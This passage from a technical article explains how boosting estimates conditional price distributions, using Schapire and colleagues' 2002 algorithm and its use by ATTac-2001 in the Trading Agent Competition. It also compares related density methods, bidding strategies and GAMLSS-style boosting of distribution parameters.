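This expression differs from the total loss, but reducing it also reduces the loss. The argument comes from Collins, Schapire and Singer, in *Logistic Regression, AdaBoost and Bregman Distances*, which supplied the boosting method for the 2002 algorithm. For a single pair, adding h changes the logistic loss by

$$\ln\frac{1+e^{-s(f+h)}}{1+e^{-sf}}=\ln\!\big(1+W(e^{-sh}-1)\big)\le W(e^{-sh}-1),$$

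because $\ln(1+u)\le u$. The sum of the right-hand sides is therefore an upper bound on the change in total loss. Choosing h = 0 makes this bound zero, so the best available h cannot increase the loss.

Collins and colleagues obtained the method by slightly changing AdaBoost, an early and widely used boosting algorithm for classification. AdaBoost minimizes the exponential loss $e^{-sf}$, and its weights can become extremely large for examples the model keeps getting wrong. With the logistic loss, no weight can exceed 1. The negative gradient of this loss is $s_{ij}W_{ij}$, so the new weights are also the sizes of the negative gradients in Friedman's recipe. Friedman would fit a tree to these gradients by least squares, whereas this algorithm minimizes the exponential bound directly.

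Collins and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, the logistic loss on the training data approaches the lowest value that any weighted sum of the base learners can reach. Both auction papers cite this result but state it for the weighted sum in a single round, apparently by mistake. The proof does not cover accuracy on new cases, which too many rounds can reduce through overfitting. Schapire and colleagues ran a fixed 300 rounds and described neither early stopping nor a learning rate.

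### One split with k outputs

The base learner is a decision stump on a feature $\phi(x)$ with threshold θ, and it returns a separate number for each breakpoint:

$$h(x,j)=\begin{cases}A_j & \text{if } \phi(x)\ge\theta,\\ B_j & \text{if } \phi(x)<\theta,\\ C_j & \text{if } \phi(x)\text{ is unknown.}\end{cases}$$

The search for the best stump follows *BoosTexter* (Schapire and Singer, 2000), a system that can assign several topics to the same document. Binned outcomes can also have several labels, since a price of 65 is both "at least 50" and "at least 60".

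Consider one leaf of a possible stump and one breakpoint. Let $W_+$ be the total weight of the leaf's cases at or above the breakpoint, and $W_-$ the weight of those below it. A leaf value a contributes $W_+e^{-a}+W_-e^{a}$ to the expression that the round minimizes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a=\tfrac12\ln\frac{W_+}{W_-},\qquad\text{with a contribution of } 2\sqrt{W_+W_-}.$$

The algorithm adds these contributions over all leaves and breakpoints and picks the feature and threshold with the lowest total. If all of a leaf's cases are on the same side of a breakpoint, one of the weights is zero and the best value is infinite. Schapire and Singer avoid this by adding a small constant ε to both weights. They use ε = 1/(mk) when all the weights sum to 1, which limits the size of the leaf values to about $\tfrac12\ln(mk)$.

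The four past bicycle sales illustrate one round. Breakpoints at 50 and 80 divide them as evenly as possible, with one, two and one in the three bins. All eight weights start at 0.5. Splitting bicycle A from the others gives a total of 1.41, lower than the 2.00 from splitting between ages 2 and 5, so the algorithm separates A. The weights sum to 4, so the equivalent of Schapire and Singer's constant is 4/8 = 0.5. The leaf values are 0.35 at both breakpoints for A, and 0.20 at 50 and −0.69 at 80 for the other three.

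| Bicycle | Age | Price | Probability of at least 50 | Probability of at least 80 | New weight at 50 | New weight at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 95 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| B | 2 | 65 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| C | 5 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| D | 5 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Bicycle D at the 50-dollar breakpoint gets the largest new weight, because D sold for less than 50 dollars and the model gives a probability of 0.55 to a price of at least 50. No stump on age can separate D from C, so with more rounds, the forecast for a five-year-old bicycle approaches equal chances of a price between 40 and 50 and a price between 50 and 80. The squared-error model in the earlier example approached a single price of 50 for the same bicycles.

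Because the leaf values differ between breakpoints, one stump can change the spread and skew of the forecast as well as its centre. For example, a feature may greatly raise the chance of a very high price while barely changing the chance of a low one. But all the breakpoints share the same split. A feature that matters only for the most expensive tenth of bicycles affects about five of the 50 breakpoints, and it competes for the split with features that improve predictions at all of them.

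A separate stump for each breakpoint would remove this constraint, but 300 rounds would then require 15,000 stumps. *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* (Chapelle, Vayatis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in current boosting software. Training one tree per target is slow, but sharing splits often means treating the targets as fully correlated, which introduces bias. In the 2002 algorithm, sharing affects only where the stumps split, because each breakpoint has its own leaf values.

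Stumps also rule out interactions between features. Each stump uses one feature, so $f(x,j)$ is a sum of separate effects, and the effect of age on the score can't depend on the make. This limit is easy to remove because, as Stone and colleagues note, the base learner can take any form.

### From scores to a distribution

With $p_0=1$ and $p_{k+1}=0$, the probability of bin j is the chance of reaching its lower edge minus the chance of reaching its upper edge:

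$$\Pr(b_j\le y<b_{j+1}\mid x)=p_j-p_{j+1},\qquad f(y\mid x)=\frac{p_j-p_{j+1}}{b_{j+1}-b_j}\ \text{ inside the bin.}$$

At one point, the text of both papers gives the difference in the opposite order, which would make the probabilities negative, but the pseudocode gives the correct order.

The probabilities $p_j$ must not increase from one breakpoint to the next, since a price of at least 100 is also a price of at least 50. They can't increase in the first round, because all the weights are equal and fewer cases reach each higher breakpoint. Later rounds fit the leaf values to unequal weights, so the scores can cross. Boosted quantiles can cross in a similar way.

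Before computing probabilities, the algorithm replaces f with the average of two non-increasing functions. One is the lowest such function that is nowhere below f, and the other is the highest that is nowhere above it:

$$\overline f(x,j)=\max_{j\le j'\le k}f(x,j'),\qquad \underline f(x,j)=\min_{1\le j'\le j}f(x,j'),\qquad f'=\frac{\overline f+\underline f}{2}.$$

Suppose the outcome ranges from 0 to 200, the breakpoints are 20, 50 and 100, and the scores for one case are 1.0, −0.5 and −0.2. Before the repair, the probabilities of exceeding 50 and 100 are 0.38 and 0.45, so the bin between them would have a probability of −0.07.

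| Breakpoint | Score | Upper function | Lower function | Repaired score | Repaired probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| 50 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.413 |
| 100 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.413 |

The four bins now have probabilities of about 0.27, 0.32, 0 and 0.41. To draw a sample, the algorithm picks a bin with these probabilities and then a uniformly random point inside it. The mean is the average of the bin midpoints, weighted by the bin probabilities:

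$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}(p_j-p_{j+1})\,\frac{b_j+b_{j+1}}{2}.$$

Here the mean is 0.269 · 10 + 0.318 · 35 + 0 · 75 + 0.413 · 150, or about 76. The 2002 paper appears to print a minus sign in the fraction, which would average half the bin widths instead of the midpoints. The 2003 article has the plus sign. The CDF is a straight line within each bin, so quantiles are easy to find too. The median is about 42 and the 0.9 quantile is about 176.

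The forecast mean lies in the bin with zero probability. When the scores at neighbouring breakpoints cross, the repair always gives zero probability to the bin between them. If $f(x,j)<f(x,j+1)$, the upper and lower functions each have the same value at both breakpoints, so the repaired probabilities there are equal.

If the outcome is 75, the log score of this forecast is infinite. The CRPS is about 25, because it gives some credit for probability in the bins on either side. The loss that the algorithm minimizes, the sum of the logistic losses at the three breakpoints, would be only 1.73, so training does little to prevent such gaps. The gaps matter little if the forecast is used only to estimate an average from many samples.

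### Bin count and hard edges

Schapire and colleagues did not compare different values of k. In a footnote to the 2003 article, they write that they expect the algorithm not to be sensitive to k once it is large enough. This is plausible for the CDF, but less so for the density. With 51 equally likely bins, each has a probability of about 0.02. If the estimate of $p_j$ is too low by 0.01 and that of $p_{j+1}$ too high by 0.01, the CDF is off by only 0.01 at each threshold, but the estimated probability of the bin between them is about zero. Narrower bins make such errors larger relative to the bin's true probability, while wider bins hide more of the shape of the distribution.

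The bins are also the same for every case. If the true distribution for one bicycle is much narrower than the bin it falls in, the forecast still spreads the probability over the whole bin.

The outermost edges cause a different problem, because the forecast gives no probability to values outside the range of the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 training outcomes and 500 new ones from the same continuous distribution. Each new outcome has a 2/1,001 chance of falling outside the training range, so on average about one of the 500 will do so and get an infinite log score.

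Long tails also distort the top bin. Suppose this bin runs from 400 to 2,000 dollars because one bicycle sold for 2,000, but the average sale in it is 500. The algorithm spreads the bin's probability evenly, which puts the bin's mean at its midpoint of 1,200. If a bicycle has a 10% chance of landing in this bin, its forecast mean is then 70 dollars too high.

Schapire and colleagues judged the algorithm by how well it worked in the auctions. Stone and colleagues state that they did not test it on more general learning problems or compare it with other conditional density estimators.

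Frank and Bouckaert (2009), in *Conditional Density Estimation with Class Probability Estimators*, later filled part of this gap. They kept the constant density within bins and the repair step, but used random forests and support vector machines to estimate the probabilities at the breakpoints. Their results therefore concern the histogram more than the boosting. They compared it with two smoother densities built from the same bin probabilities. Both start by sharing out each bin's probability among the training outcomes in it:

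$$w_i(x)=n\,\frac{\Pr(\text{bin of }y_i\mid x)}{\text{number of training outcomes in that bin}},$$

where n is the total number of training outcomes. One method fits a single normal distribution to the weighted outcomes. The other, a kernel estimator, places a small normal curve on each outcome and adds up the curves according to the weights. This uses the position of the outcomes within a bin, which the histogram ignores.

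With random forests and 10 bins, the kernel estimator had a significantly better log score than the histogram on 24 of 34 datasets and a significantly worse one on three. Frank and Bouckaert also compared each method with a baseline, a smooth density that ignored the features. The histogram did worse than the baseline on 14 datasets with 10 bins and on 22 with 20 bins, while the kernel estimator did worse on seven and eight. On a dataset of car fuel economy, doubling the number of bins cut the histogram's advantage over the baseline from 0.72 bits per case to 0.02, while the kernel estimator's advantage stayed at about 1.4 bits. But more bins sometimes helped. On a body-fat dataset, the histogram improved from 2.56 to 3.38 bits and beat the kernel estimator.

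The histogram's 95% prediction intervals often covered too few outcomes. On one basketball dataset they covered 75% of outcomes, while the kernel estimator's intervals covered 94% and were narrower.

These comparisons were possible only because Frank and Bouckaert had first removed the zeros from the histogram. Their adjusted density is

$$f'_{\text{bins}}(y\mid x)=\frac{n\,f_{\text{bins}}(y\mid x)+g(y)}{n+2},$$

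where g is a constant, $1/(b_{k+1}-b_0)$, inside the training range and half of a normal curve beyond each end. This amounts to adding two imaginary outcomes, one spread over the whole range and one divided between the two tails. With 1,000 training outcomes, the log score for the outcome of 75 in the earlier example would be 12.2 instead of infinite. That is still a heavy penalty, given that an outcome of 30 would score about 4.6.

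Dividing the outcome into bins did not make the predicted means much less accurate. Frank and Bouckaert computed these means from the weighted training outcomes. With random forests and 20 bins, the means had significantly lower squared error than bagged regression trees on 11 of 36 datasets and higher error on two. *Fast Conditional Density Estimation for Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships* (2010) applied the approach to predicting the activity of chemical compounds and found the kernel version with random forests highly competitive with Gaussian process regression, a standard method that forecasts a normal distribution.

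### Other ways to classify by threshold or bin

Statisticians had already used regression at separate thresholds before the 2002 algorithm. Chapelle and colleagues trace this approach, which they call distributional regression, to work by Hall and colleagues in 1999 and Koenker and colleagues in 2013. It codes each outcome as 1 if it is at most t and 0 otherwise, and then regresses this indicator on the features:

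$$F(t\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{Y\le t\}\mid x\big].$$

Any regression method that estimates a mean can estimate these probabilities, including ordinary gradient boosting with squared error. The total squared error over evenly spaced thresholds is proportional to an approximation of the CRPS. Separate regressions can still cross, and squared error can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Chapelle and colleagues add that the number of thresholds has to grow with the data for the method to keep learning finer detail, so boosting a separate model for each threshold takes a lot of computation.

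Hazard models avoid crossing by changing what the classifier predicts. The hazard of bin j is the probability that the outcome falls in that bin, given that it has reached the bin's lower edge:

$$\lambda_j(x)=\Pr(y<b_{j+1}\mid y\ge b_j,\,x),\qquad \Pr(\text{bin }j\mid x)=\lambda_j\prod_{l<j}(1-\lambda_l).$$

If the first three of four bins have hazards of 0.27, 0.43 and 0.10, their probabilities are 0.27, 0.31 and 0.04, and the last bin gets the remaining 0.37. The probability of exceeding each breakpoint is the previous one multiplied by one minus the bin's hazard. Since that factor lies between 0 and 1, the probabilities never increase from one breakpoint to the next and need no correction. A bin has zero probability only if its own hazard is 0 or an earlier bin's hazard is 1.

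To train such a model, each example becomes one row for every bin it reached, labeled 1 for the bin where it stopped and 0 for the earlier ones. A single classifier then learns from all the rows, with the bin number as an extra feature. With 51 equally filled bins, this produces about 26 rows per example, compared with 50 example-breakpoint pairs in the 2002 algorithm. Chapelle and colleagues credit this pooled approach to Díaz Muñoz and van der Laan (2011) and list it among methods that work with gradient boosting. It is weakest in the upper tail, because few examples remain there to estimate the hazards, and errors from all the earlier bins carry over.

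A third option is to treat the bins as classes and train an ordinary multiclass classifier. The model has a score $g_j(x)$ for each bin and converts the scores into probabilities that are always positive and sum to 1:

$$\pi_j(x)=\frac{e^{g_j(x)}}{\sum_{l=0}^{k}e^{g_l(x)}}.$$

Collins and colleagues showed that their boosting methods extend to several classes without modification. The usual loss is $-\ln\pi_j$ for the bin that contains the outcome. It differs from the log score of the histogram density only by the logarithm of the bin's width, which the model cannot change. The pooled hazard model minimizes the same loss, because multiplying the probabilities of the labels in an example's rows gives the probability of its bin. Both methods therefore penalize assigning almost no probability to a bin whenever a training outcome falls in it, which the 2002 loss does not do directly.

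The multiclass loss ignores the order of the bins, however, and Frank and Bouckaert point out that this order may be worth using. If a forecast puts too little probability on the correct bin, the multiclass loss is the same whether the rest is in the next bin or twenty bins away. The 2002 loss takes distance into account, because misplaced probability affects every breakpoint between its bin and the correct one.

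## A test in simulated travel auctions

Schapire and colleagues developed their algorithm for ATTac-2001, a program that competed in the Trading Agent Competition. In this annual tournament, bidding programs called agents play a simulated travel-booking game. Each game ends with a score, so the researchers could check whether better price forecasts led to higher profits.

### The game

Eight agents act as rival travel agencies in each 12-minute game. Every agent has eight clients who want to fly to Tampa and back within the same five days, and it buys what they need in 28 simultaneous auctions. Eight auctions sell flights, whose prices tend to rise during the game. Another eight sell hotel rooms, with one auction for each of two hotels on each of four nights. Agents trade entertainment tickets with each other in the remaining twelve.

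A complete trip earns 1,000 points, minus 100 for each day the arrival or departure differs from the client's preferred date, plus bonuses for the better hotel and for entertainment. A trip that lacks a flight or a hotel room for any night earns nothing. The agent's score is the total for its clients minus what it spent.

Each hotel auction has 16 rooms. The 16 highest bids win, and all the winners pay the 16th-highest bid. From the fourth minute on, one randomly chosen hotel auction closes every minute. Agents can't resell rooms or withdraw bids, so an agent may win a room for the first night and then find the second night too expensive. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald, 2012) calls this the exposure problem, where the value of a good in one auction depends on the uncertain outcome of others. Flights make the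 problem worse because they cost more when bought late, but the best travel days depend on hotel prices that are still unknown.

### Forecasting the hotel prices

ATTac-2001 learned to predict hotel closing prices from earlier games. Each past game supplied one training example per minute for every hotel auction still open. The features were the minutes remaining, each room type's current or final price, the closing time of every hotel auction and the flight prices. For the semifinals and finals, the team added the opponents' identities. The outcome y was the rise from the current price to the closing price, which kept the forecast from falling below the current price.

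The team trained eight models with the method described in the previous section. They treated the first and last nights alike, and also the two middle nights, because the game is symmetric in time. That left four kinds of room, each with one model for the first minute and one for the rest of the game.

The closing times were known for past games but not for the game in progress. The rules do fix their probabilities, however. The agent therefore drew a random closing order o for the open auctions and then drew prices given that order. Over many draws, this samples from

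$$f(y\mid x)=\sum_o \Pr(o)\,f(y\mid x,o).$$

### Bidding the difference an item makes

To bid on an item, ATTac-2001 first drew a list Y of prices for all the other hotel rooms. It then computed two profits at those prices: $\pi_1(Y)$, the most it could earn if it already owned the item, and $\pi_0(Y)$, the most it could earn if it could never get the item. Buying at price r is worthwhile as long as $\pi_1-r$ is at least $\pi_0$. The agent repeated this for a set S of sampled price lists and bid the average difference:

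$$r=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{Y\in S}\big[\pi_1(Y)-\pi_0(Y)\big].$$

The item's own price does not appear in the formula. If the bid decides only whether the agent buys the item, not how much it pays, the best bid is what the item is worth to the agent.

Stone and colleagues illustrate the rule with a bidder who values a camera alone at $50, a flash alone at $10 and the two together at $100. The bidder must decide how much to bid for the flash when the price of the camera is uncertain.

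| Camera price | Probability | Best profit with the flash | Best profit without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 95 | 0.25 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the camera costs 95 dollars, a bidder who owns the flash does better to skip the camera and keep just the flash, which is worth 10 dollars alone. The average difference is 30 dollars, so the agent bids that amount.

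A point forecast gives almost the same answer. The mean camera price is 68.75, and at that price the flash adds 31.25 to the profit. The two bids are close because of how the value of the flash depends on the camera price p. The value is 50 when p is below 50, 100 − p when p is between 50 and 90, and 10 when p is above 90. Between 50 and 90 the value is linear in p, so the mean is enough. The prices 40 and 95 lie just outside that range, and the errors they cause nearly cancel.

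A wider spread in the camera's price changes the result. Suppose the camera costs 40 or 160 dollars with equal probability. The flash is then worth 50 or 10 dollars, so the agent should bid 30. An agent that uses a point forecast at the mean of 100 would bid 10. If the flash sells for 20, an agent that uses the full distribution buys it and gains 10 dollars on average, while the agent with the point forecast does not buy it.

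The agent also uses these samples to decide when to buy a flight. For each sampled list of hotel prices, it computes how much more it could earn if it were free to choose another flight. The average of these gains is the benefit of waiting, which the agent compares with the expected rise in the fare. If the flight is the best choice in every sample, waiting has no benefit and the agent buys at once. An agent that relied on a single price forecast would always calculate the benefit of waiting as zero.

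The bidding rule assumes that the agent's own bids don't move prices, which is unrealistic when eight agents compete for 16 rooms. The team therefore added a correction estimated from past bids. The first two rooms in an auction cost the forecast price each, and every additional room raises the price of all of them by about 35%. At a forecast price of 100, two rooms cost 200 in total and four cost about 729.

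### Three years of tournaments

Nineteen teams entered the 2001 competition. In the 24-game final, ATTac-2001 averaged 3,622 points and finished second to livingagents, which averaged 3,670. (Schapire and colleagues put the gap at two points per game, but the 2003 article's account of the last game also implies 48.) When the competition's organisers at the University of Michigan adjusted the scores for how easy each agent's clients were to satisfy, ATTac-2001 came first, with 4,154 points against 4,094 for livingagents. Neither ranking is strong evidence, since livingagents won the last game by 647 points.

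In 2002 the team entered ATTac-2001 again with its price models unchanged. The agent came first in the 440-game seeding round by the official weighted score, two points ahead of SouthamptonTAC, which had a higher unweighted average. The team retrained the models on games from 2002 for the semifinals, where the agent finished sixth of eight and was eliminated.

This is more likely due to a faulty model than to bad luck over 14 games. Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2011), in *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, collected the 2002 agents' price forecasts for 60 semifinal and final games. The 2001 models predicted those prices much better than the retrained ones. Another agent learned good forecasts from game data that year, so the 2002 games were usable for training. They suspect a bug from a last-minute change of computers. The team went back to the 2001 models for the 2003 competition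 and won it.

### Seven ways to forecast a price

Tournament results depend on the quality of an agent's forecasts as well as everything else it does. Stone and colleagues therefore put seven price predictors into otherwise identical copies of ATTac-2001 and had the copies play each other.

Six of the eight players forecast room prices from one of three sources: the boosted model, past prices for the same type of room, or past prices for the same type of room and closing time. For each source, one player drew samples from the forecast distribution and the other used only its expected value. The seventh player assumed that each room would sell at its current price. The eighth, EarlyBidder, imitated livingagents. It used average past prices to plan its purchases at the start, bid $1,001 for each room in its plan, and never revised the plan.

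The experiment had three phases. The first had 126 games, and the predictors used data from the 2001 tournament. The second had 157 games and the third 622, with retraining every six hours. By the third phase, the training data came only from the experiment. The table gives scores relative to the average of all eight agents in the same game.

| Agent | First phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted model, expected price | 105.2 | 166.2 ± 20.8 |
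| Boosted model, samples | 27.8 | 122.3 ± 19.4 |
| EarlyBidder | 140.3 | 117.0 ± 18.0 |
| Past prices, expected price | −28.8 | −11.5 ± 21.7 |
| Past prices, samples | −72.0 | −44.1 ± 18.2 |
| Past prices by closing time, expected price | 8.6 | −60.1 ± 19.7 |
| Past prices by closing time, samples | −147.5 | −91.1 ± 17.6 |
| Current price | −33.7 | −198.8 ± 26.0 |

The boosted predictors took the top two places in the third phase, well ahead of the others. But the agent scored higher when it used the expected price than when it used samples, even though the team had designed it to use samples. Stone and colleagues call the ± values standard deviations, but the values shrink as the number of games grows, as standard errors do. If they are standard errors, the 44-point gap between the two boosted versions is only about one and a half times its standard error. But the expected price also did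 better with the other two kinds of forecast, and in all three phases.

Stone and colleagues measured the root mean squared error of the four predictors that gave a single price. It was 56.0 for the boosted model, 66.6 for past prices, 69.8 for the current price and 71.3 for past prices by closing time. The correlation between error and score was −0.88, but with only four predictors, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Lower error also didn't always go with a higher score, since the predictor using past prices by closing time scored much better than the one using the current price.

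The experiment supports the boosted model as a predictor of prices, but it provides no evidence that the agent gained from the shape of the distribution. Even the evidence for boosting concerns expected prices, which were computed from the boosted distribution. Stone and colleagues did not compare them with predictions from a boosted model trained to predict the mean directly. They also reported no log score, CRPS or calibration check, so it is unclear whether the distributions were poor or the agent used good ones poorly.

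### Why sampling did not help

One possible explanation, according to Stone and colleagues, is that the agent drew too few samples because it had a minute or less to compute its hotel bids. Too few samples would make the averages noisy. Another is that sampling may help with some decisions and hurt others. In direct comparisons, it seemed to help most with hotel bids and to be neutral at best for flights and entertainment tickets.

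The remaining explanation is a flaw in the calculation. For each sampled price list, the agent computes its best purchases as if it already knew all those prices. In the real game it has to commit to some purchases before it knows all the prices, so the average over samples overstates what it can earn.

*Bidding under Uncertainty* (Greenwald and Boyan, 2012; first presented in 2004) shows the size of this error with another camera example. A camera and flash are worth 750 dollars together and nothing separately. The flash costs 50, and the camera costs 500 or 1,000 with equal probability. The best plan is to bid 50 for the flash and 500 for the camera. This gains 200 half the time and loses 50 the other half, when the bidder gets only the flash, for an average of 75. The calculation with known prices gives an average of 100, because a bidder who knew the prices would never buy the flash alone.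 Using the mean price errs in the other direction. The pair would cost 800, so the bidder stays out and earns nothing.

The rule can also lose money when several auctions close at the same time. Suppose three interchangeable tickets cost 1 dollar each, and owning one or more of them is worth 2 dollars. Each ticket is worth 1 dollar to a bidder who could buy another instead, so a bidder following the rule bids 1 dollar on each, wins all three, and loses 1 dollar. Bidding on just one would earn 1 dollar. A better forecast can't fix this problem because the prices are already certain.

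Greenwald and Boyan proved that when auctions close one after another, it is optimal to bid the difference that winning an item makes to the expected profit from bidding optimally in later auctions. The hotel auctions close one at a time, but they have some of the problems of simultaneous auctions because agents can't withdraw bids.

Other teams also found that averaging over samples did worse than using means. Greenwald and Boyan played teams of four identical agents against each other. Agents that averaged over the price distribution scored 964 points per game, while those that used the same rule with mean prices scored 1,908. The gap was large, though they played only 25 games. Wellman and colleagues saw a similar result with their agent, Walverine, and consider the assumption of known prices the most plausible cause.

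### Bidding early or adapting

EarlyBidder did well in the main experiment with hardly any forecasting, so Stone and colleagues tested how much its success depended on its opponents. When seven copies played 27 games against one ATTac-2001, the copies averaged −4,880 points and ATTac-2001 averaged 2,431. The early bidders' clients got better trips, but all seven agents bid 1,001 dollars for the same rooms and often had to pay that much.

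The result was different when one EarlyBidder played against seven copies of ATTac-2001. Over 197 games, EarlyBidder scored 2,869. The ATTac-2001 agents differed in how readily they postponed buying flights; they averaged between 2,494 and 2,614, and those that waited longest did best. An early bidder never buys a room it can't use, and it pays reasonable prices as long as the others avoid expensive hotels. Stone and colleagues suggest that adapting is better when prices vary a lot and committing early is better when they are stable. The agents did not retrain during these games, which may have held ATTac-2001 back.

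### What made the forecasts accurate

The comparison by Wellman and colleagues gives more evidence of where the boosted model's accuracy came from. They judged each forecast by its regret, which here means the average profit lost, across clients' possible preferences, by choosing a client's trip using the predicted prices instead of the actual ones.

Thirteen agents in the survey predicted hotel prices, and most used averages from past games. Only the 2001 version of ATTac's boosted model and Walverine's predictor had lower regret than the best fixed list of prices the researchers could find in hindsight. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

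Walverine used no past prices. It assumed the market would settle where demand for rooms equals supply, and computed those prices from the flight prices, its own clients and the known distribution of other clients' preferences. When Wellman and colleagues withheld the flight prices, Walverine's regret rose from 38.0 to 47.9 points per client. Cheap flights on a given day attract travellers, which raises room prices around that day. The boosted model had to learn this relationship from data, and it seems to have done so about as well as Walverine, which started from economic theory.

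Lower regret also led to higher scores. In three sets of games between versions of Walverine, the agent's score rose by 8.9 to 11.6 points for each one-point drop in regret per client. With eight clients, one would expect a rise of about 8. But Wellman and colleagues compared only the mean of each forecast distribution, so their study does not measure the value of forecasting the spread.

### Agents that made better use of the samples

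Greenwald and Boyan's agent, RoxyBot-02, benefited from the distribution by using it to choose among complete sets of bids. It generated several sets, tested each on 50 sampled price lists, and submitted the one with the highest average profit. A set that often left the agent with useless rooms scored badly, even if each bid looked reasonable by itself. Over 50 games, RoxyBot-02 averaged 2,031 points, against 1,837 for an earlier version that relied on mean prices.

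A later method, sample average approximation, searches for the best set of bids directly. If $\pi(b,Y)$ is the profit from submitting the bids b when the prices turn out to be Y, it solves

$$\max_b\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{Y\in S}\pi(b,Y).$$

The same bids have to work for every sampled price list, so the agent can't plan as if it knew the prices.

*Comparison of Bidding Algorithms for Simultaneous Auctions* (Lee, 2007) tested eight bidding methods in a simplified game where all hotel auctions closed at once. The agents knew the true distribution of prices, so forecasting errors did not affect the comparison. As the spread of prices grew, sample average approximation began to outperform the other methods, and its two versions ranked first and second at the largest spread. A method that used only mean prices but limited its bids to goods in a single planned set of purchases ranked third. ATTac-2001's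 averaging rule ranked seventh, just ahead of the same rule applied to mean prices. Sampling therefore helped that rule a little in this test, but planning the bids together helped much more.

*RoxyBot-06* (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014) describes the agent that won the 2006 competition with sample average approximation. The agent predicted hotel prices by simulating the auctions rather than by boosting. For each simulation, it drew 56 new random clients to stand in for those of its opponents. Each simulation produced a price for every room, and these prices could all occur together. ATTac-2001's separate models captured such links between prices only through the features and closing order that they shared.

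In this method, the number of samples limits how high the agent can bid. It never needs to bid above the highest price in its samples, because that bid already wins in all of them. If the forecasts are perfect, the real price is as likely as any of the S samples to be the highest, so it exceeds them all with probability 1/(S + 1). With 49 samples, this is 2% per room type. If the prices are independent, the agent can win all eight types at most $0.98^8$, or about 85%, of the time. Greenwald and colleagues fixed this by adding artificial price lists in which one price was at its upper limit.

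RoxyBot-06's win is weak evidence that forecasting distributions helps. The agent beat Walverine, which forecast a single price for each hotel room, by 0.22 points out of about 4,032 over 165 games. On the first day it accidentally used point forecasts for entertainment tickets and finished third. It did better once the team corrected this, but from the second day they also let it bid on flights more often, and they credit the win to the flight bidding.

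Their controlled experiment is better evidence. Over 1,000 simplified games, all the agents used the same price forecasts and differed only in how they bid. Sample average approximation scored highest when the agents' own bids set the prices, and it was among the best when a simulator set them. The distribution was useful in these games because the agent chose all its bids together.

### Spectrum auctions

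Schapire and colleagues expected their approach to apply to the US government's auctions of radio spectrum, where telecommunications companies bid for regional licences at the same time. A company that wants national coverage faces the same problem as the travel agents, because the value of one licence depends on which others the company wins. One such auction had raised over 16 billion dollars.

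Stone and colleagues later reported extending the approach to a detailed simulation of these auctions. They found a strategy that raised bidders' profits well above those from a reasonable default strategy. It relied on demand reduction, in which companies bid for fewer licences to keep prices down. Their article gives no figures for the gain and does not test the boosted price model in these auctions.

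## Boosting the parameters of a chosen distribution

The 2002 algorithm estimates about 50 probabilities for every case and assumes almost nothing about the shape of the distribution. Assuming a shape leaves much less to estimate. If the price of a bicycle follows a normal distribution, its mean μ and standard deviation σ determine the whole distribution, so boosting only has to learn how these two numbers depend on the features. The resulting density is smooth, its quantiles can't cross, and its tails extend beyond the training data.

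Statisticians have used such models since 2005 under the name generalized additive models for location, scale and shape, or GAMLSS. The forecaster picks a family of distributions D and lets each of its K parameters vary with the features:

$$y\mid x\sim D\big(\theta_1(x),\dots,\theta_K(x)\big),\qquad g_k\big(\theta_k(x)\big)=\eta_k(x).$$

Each $\eta_k$ is a sum of base learners, and the link function $g_k$ keeps the parameter in its allowed range. For example, a standard deviation σ must be positive, so the trees add up to log σ, which can take any sign.

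The family has to suit the kind of outcome. Hofner, Mayr and Schmid (2014), in *gamboostLSS*, describe an R package that offers these families, among others:

| Outcome | Family | What boosting predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | Normal | Mean, log of the standard deviation |
| Any number, with heavy tails | Student's t | Centre, log of the scale, log of the degrees of freedom |
| Positive number | Gamma | Log of the mean, log of a spread parameter |
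| Count with extra variance | Negative binomial | Log of the mean, log of a spread parameter |
| Count with many zeros | Zero-inflated Poisson | Log of the mean, log-odds of an extra zero |

For counts, the simplest family is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 100 helmets must have a standard deviation of 10. The negative binomial has variance $\mu+\alpha\mu^2$, so with the same mean, α = 0.15 gives the standard deviation of 40 from the earlier example.

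### Gradients for a normal forecast

The usual loss is the log score. With $s=\log\sigma$, the score of a normal forecast is

$$S=s+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2e^{2s}}+\tfrac12\log 2\pi,$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial s}=1-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Boosting moves the parameters against the gradient, which moves μ towards the outcome. It also narrows the forecast if the outcome is within one standard deviation of μ and widens it otherwise.

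Suppose μ = 0, σ = 2 and the outcome is 6. The gradient with respect to (μ, log σ) is (−1.5, −8). A step of 0.1 times the gradient, taken in the downhill direction, raises μ to only 0.15 but raises log σ by 0.8, which takes σ from 2 to about 4.5. The forecast widens much more than it moves towards the outcome.

The gradients for μ and log σ are not comparable, because μ is in dollars and log σ has no unit. Switching from dollars to cents divides the gradient for μ by 100, even though μ must then move 100 times as far. The update also depends on which parameter we use for the spread. A step size of 0.1 takes σ to 4.5 if we use log σ, 2.4 if we use σ, and 2.02 if we use σ².

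The natural gradient reduces this dependence by measuring the length of a step by how much the distribution changes, not by how much the parameters change. For the log score, it is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information, which is an average over outcomes drawn from the forecast itself:

$$\mathcal I(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla S\,\nabla S^{\top}\big],\qquad \tilde\nabla S=\mathcal I(\theta)^{-1}\nabla S.$$

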